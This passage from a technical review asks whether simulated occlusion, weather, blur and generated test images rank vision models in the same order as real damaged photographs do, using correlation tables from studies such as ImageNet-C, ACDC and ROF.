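Pasted cut-outs could imitate these scenes if researchers chose the occluders to match. For Deep Feature Augmentation, Kassaw and colleagues used only COCO objects from outside the 23 target classes, but they do not say whether they did the same for the cut-out test. A more informative test would use three sets of pictures, with same-class animals pasted over the target in one, other animals in another and unrelated objects in the third. Researchers could then label the occluders in a sample of the real test pictures and compare the real and synthetic rankings for each kind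 of occluder.

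## Evidence from weather, blur and faces

Researchers also simulate fog, snow and blur, and some have checked these simulations against photographs with real damage. Models often rank in much the same order on simulated damage as on real damage, but the agreement depends heavily on the type of damage. For blur, the ranking on simulated images is much closer to the real one than the ranking on undamaged images is. Pasted occluders rarely had this advantage on IRUO.

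### Simulated and real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture rather than the whole picture. They used models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in typical weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. They list 26 combinations of design and underlying network for Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

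The simulated test used the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures, altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness and JPEG compression. Each alteration has five strengths, and the test used strength 3 because earlier work had found 1 too weak and 5 too strong. The real test used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. The score was mean intersection over union. This is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to a class, divided by the number that either assigned to it, averaged over all classes.

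The intervals in the table were calculated from the published correlations as if the 26 combinations were independent. Many of them share a design or an underlying network, so the true intervals are wider.

| Simulated | Real | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
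| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated damage is a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of damage. The result doesn't depend much on how accuracy is measured. The correlations range from 0.782 to 0.858 for average accuracy per class and from 0.688 to 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels.

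These are all Pearson correlations, not rank correlations, so one very weak model could raise them. Cityscapes and ACDC also show different streets, so a model that handles new places poorly could do relatively worse on the real test for reasons unrelated to weather.

#### The missing baseline

Agnihotri and colleagues do not compare their correlations with the one between ACDC scores and accuracy on undamaged Cityscapes pictures. Without that comparison, the correlation of 0.759 between simulated and real scores can't show that simulating the damage was worth the effort. The same 0.759 is compatible with very different partial correlations once accuracy on undamaged pictures is controlled for. If that accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with the real scores and 0.9 with the simulated ones, the partial correlation would be only 0.15. If the two correlations were 0.5 and 0.6, it would be 0.66.

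*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the ACDC comparison and again leaves out the undamaged pictures. It also compares accuracy on undamaged pictures with accuracy under simulated damage on ADE20K, another segmentation dataset, and finds that models better at one are generally better at the other, with exceptions. InternImage does fairly well on both, while DeepLabV3, an older design, holds up poorly under damage. A simulated test could therefore add information beyond undamaged accuracy for these models, but only if the same exceptions appear in real weather.

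The comparison would take little work, since the models' scores on undamaged Cityscapes pictures are easy to measure. If those scores correlate with the scores in real fog at above 0.35, someone choosing a model for foggy streets would do better to use them than the scores in simulated fog.

### Simulated and real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) contains enough numbers to make this comparison for classifiers. The researchers collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". The simulated test was ImageNet-C, which applies the same 15 types of damage to ordinary ImageNet pictures. Four of these are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom).

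Nine of the ten models are versions of ResNet-50 that differ in training or have an added attention module. The tenth is ResNet-152, a larger network. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Undamaged | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 + DeepAugment + AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50 + DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
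| ResNet-50 + AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 + more pretraining | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 + attention module | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 + style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50 + speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 + adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

AugMix applies random chains of simple changes, such as rotation, to the training pictures. DeepAugment passes them through image-processing networks with scrambled weights. Style transfer repaints them to look like artworks, and adversarial training adds changes designed to fool the classifier.

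Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models rank similarly on simulated and real blur. Calculated from the published error rates, Spearman's rho is 0.94 between simulated and real blur, compared with 0.47 between undamaged pictures and real blur. The partial correlation is also 0.94, well above the chance threshold of about 0.67 for ten models. A buyer who relied on simulated blur would have chosen the model that does best on real blur, while one who relied on undamaged pictures would have chosen ResNet-152, whose error rate on real blur is 2.6 points higher.

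The low rho for undamaged pictures is partly due to that best model. Without it, rho rises from 0.47 to 0.71, while rho for simulated blur stays at 0.92. Small differences in the table are also unreliable. With 1,000 photographs and an error rate near 55%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the models ranked second to fifth on real blur are only 0.6 points apart.

These models resemble those in the vehicle benchmark more than those on IRUO. Most of the training methods change accuracy by less than 2 points on undamaged pictures but by much more on blurred ones, so no single line fits the relationship between the two accuracies well. The result supports using a simulated test when the candidates differ mainly in training designed for damaged pictures, but it is weaker evidence for doing so when they differ mainly in architecture.

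#### Real occlusion in clothing photographs

The same paper also tests real occlusion, but without a simulated counterpart. In DeepFashion Remixed, Hendrycks and colleagues trained nine models to recognise clothing in photographs with medium occlusion, then tested them on heavily occluded clothing. Rho between the scores on ordinary and heavily occluded test pictures is 0.80 (again calculated from the published scores).

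One of the nine models had trained with Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from pictures much as a pasted box would. It scored 1.4 points higher than the plain model under heavy occlusion and 1.3 points higher on ordinary pictures. Style transfer, which covers nothing, gained 2.0 points under heavy occlusion and 2.6 on ordinary pictures. For blur, accuracy on simulated damage appears to be a better guide than accuracy on undamaged pictures, but these results suggest that this may not hold for occlusion, even for similar training methods.

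### Averaging over several types of damage

In the weather study, the average over 15 types of simulated damage does better than simulated fog or brightness alone. One explanation is that each type reflects a model's general resistance to damage plus quirks of its own, and the quirks partly cancel in the average. If every simulated type has a correlation r with the real test, and any two simulated types have a correlation s with each other, the average of k equally variable types has a correlation of

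$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)s}}$$

When r and s are both 0.5, averaging 15 types raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.68. If s is 0.9 instead, the types are mostly redundant, and averaging them raises the correlation only to 0.53.

The weather study doesn't test this explanation directly, because it correlates the average over 15 corruption types with scores on all of ACDC, but simulated fog with scores in real fog only. Nobody has reported whether the average predicts real fog scores better than simulated fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's lowest score across the 15 types correlated slightly better with ACDC scores than the average did, so averaging isn't essential for predicting them.

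The blur results are a closer test because the target stays the same. The average over all 15 types has a rho of 0.83 with real blur. Each of the four blurs has a rho between 0.87 and 0.95, so any one of them would have been a better guide than the full average.

Averaging over pasted occluders also helps little. On IRUO at level 1, ranking the fourteen models by their average rank over the five pasted occluders gives a rho of 0.84 with real occlusion, while white, black and noise boxes each give 0.87 or 0.88 alone. Without ViT, the rho for the average rises to 0.93, still below the 0.95 or 0.96 for the individual boxes. Averaging can't correct errors that all five pasted tests share, such as ranking ViT last.

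Averaging protects against a bad choice of occluder. The combined ranking is much closer to the real one than the zebra-print ranking is. Someone who doesn't know which occluder suits the forest could reasonably average over several, preferably pasted onto different photographs.

### Whether the damage has to look real

Simulated frost predicts the models' scores in real fog better than simulated fog does. The simulation lays a semi-transparent photograph of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may affect a model in much the same way as real fog. However, the intervals for frost and fog overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. A proper test of the difference would need the correlation between the two simulated scores, which the study does not report.

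Agnihotri and colleagues note that simulated and real snow look different to a person, yet this pair has the highest correlation. This is firmer evidence about whether appearance matters than the low correlation between brightness and night, because the brightness alteration makes pictures lighter, so they don't look like night.

The blur results make the point more strongly. Here is how well individual types of simulated damage rank the ten models on real blur, calculated from the published ImageNet-C errors:

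| Simulated damage | Rho with real blur |
|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.95 |
| Fog | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.90 |
| Zoom blur | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.63 |

Fog and frost do as well as the average of the four blurs and better than zoom blur. The three kinds of noise score only 0.60 to 0.66, while every other type scores at least 0.82. Noise scores low partly because of the model trained with speckle noise. Its training pictures resembled the noise tests, so it ranks second or third under simulated noise but eighth on real blur. ResNet-152 ranks third on real blur but eighth under each kind of noise.

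For occlusion, this suggests that whether any candidate classifier has trained on something like the pasted branch matters more than whether the branch looks convincing. Appearance can still matter, as it did with the zebra-print boxes on IRUO. The only dependable way to choose a synthetic occluder is to compare the ranking it produces with one from images of real occlusion.

Weather and blur are also imperfect substitutes for occlusion because they usually degrade the whole picture and leave every part of the object faintly visible. A tree trunk hides some parts completely and leaves the rest sharp. A classifier that relies on one distinctive part, such as a deer's antlers, might do well in fog but fail when a trunk hides the antlers.

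### Generated pictures for choosing a model

An image generator can create entire test pictures instead of adding damage to real ones. All the real photographs can then be used for training, since none need to be held back for choosing a model.

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) tests whether synthetic pictures can replace real, private ones when ranking classifiers. Its generator is designed to limit what the generated pictures reveal about any one training picture. Classifiers trained on generated imitations of CIFAR-10 ranked similarly on generated and real test pictures. The researchers then trained each model once on 50,000 real pictures and once on 50,000 generated ones, and tested each version on the kind of picture it was trained on. The two rankings were again similar.

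*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) uses artificial anomalies to choose among programs that detect unusual images. The datasets included pictures of birds, flowers and industrial products. For most datasets, the researchers used 20 normal pictures and a generator to make 100 artificial anomalies with each of their methods. The detector chosen using these anomalies was truly the best in seven of eight cases. With only eight cases, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%, and the count doesn't show how much less accurate the wrongly chosen detector was.

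Both results apply only weakly to pasted occluders. The private generator learned from the kind of picture it had to replace, so its test pictures could share much of what makes the real ones hard. A box of random size and position is not modelled on what hides animals in a particular forest. The anomaly result is closer in one respect, because its method starts from normal pictures and has no real examples of the problem to copy. But an anomaly detector has to notice that something is wrong, while a classifier has to recognise an animal that is partly hidden by a branch.

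### Real and pasted occlusion of faces

Sunglasses, masks and scarves often hide part of a face, and face recognition researchers often paste synthetic ones onto photos. Erakın, Demir and Ekenel (2021), in *On Recognizing Occluded Faces in the Wild*, collected real examples in a dataset called ROF. It has 3,195 images of uncovered faces, 1,686 with sunglasses and 678 with masks, from 180 people, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). Erakın and colleagues found that even powerful recognition models lost a lot of accuracy on the covered faces, and that real occlusion was harder for the models than synthetic occlusion.

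They argue that synthetic occlusion therefore can't represent the problem. That is a fair objection to using it to estimate accuracy, but the ranking can stay mostly the same even when accuracy differs greatly between synthetic and real occlusion, as on IRUO.

*A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (2020) similarly objects that the field's usual occluders, which include black or white rectangles and a picture of a baboon, don't represent real covered faces. *OCFR 2022* (2022), a face recognition competition, tried to be more realistic by placing each occluder where it belongs, such as sunglasses over the eyes and masks over the mouth, and by combining several. The organisers made 14 versions of a standard test with 6,000 pairs of faces. But the competition scored its entrants only on synthetic occlusion, so its results can't show whether the same entrants would lead on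 real covered faces.

Position probably matters more for faces than for most objects. If one model relies mainly on the eyes and another on the mouth, sunglasses favour the model that uses the mouth and masks favour the one that uses the eyes, while randomly placed rectangles average over both effects. Tall grass similarly hides an animal's legs far more often than its back. The conservation group could imitate this by pasting its occluders over the lower part of each animal.

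To test the ranking directly, researchers could paste sunglasses and masks onto the uncovered faces in ROF, then rank several recognition models on those pictures and on its photos of faces that were actually covered. The occluders would match in kind and position, so a disagreement between the two rankings would be easier to trace to pasting than it is on IRUO. Face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, so researchers would still need to check the result on classifiers that name an animal behind a branch.
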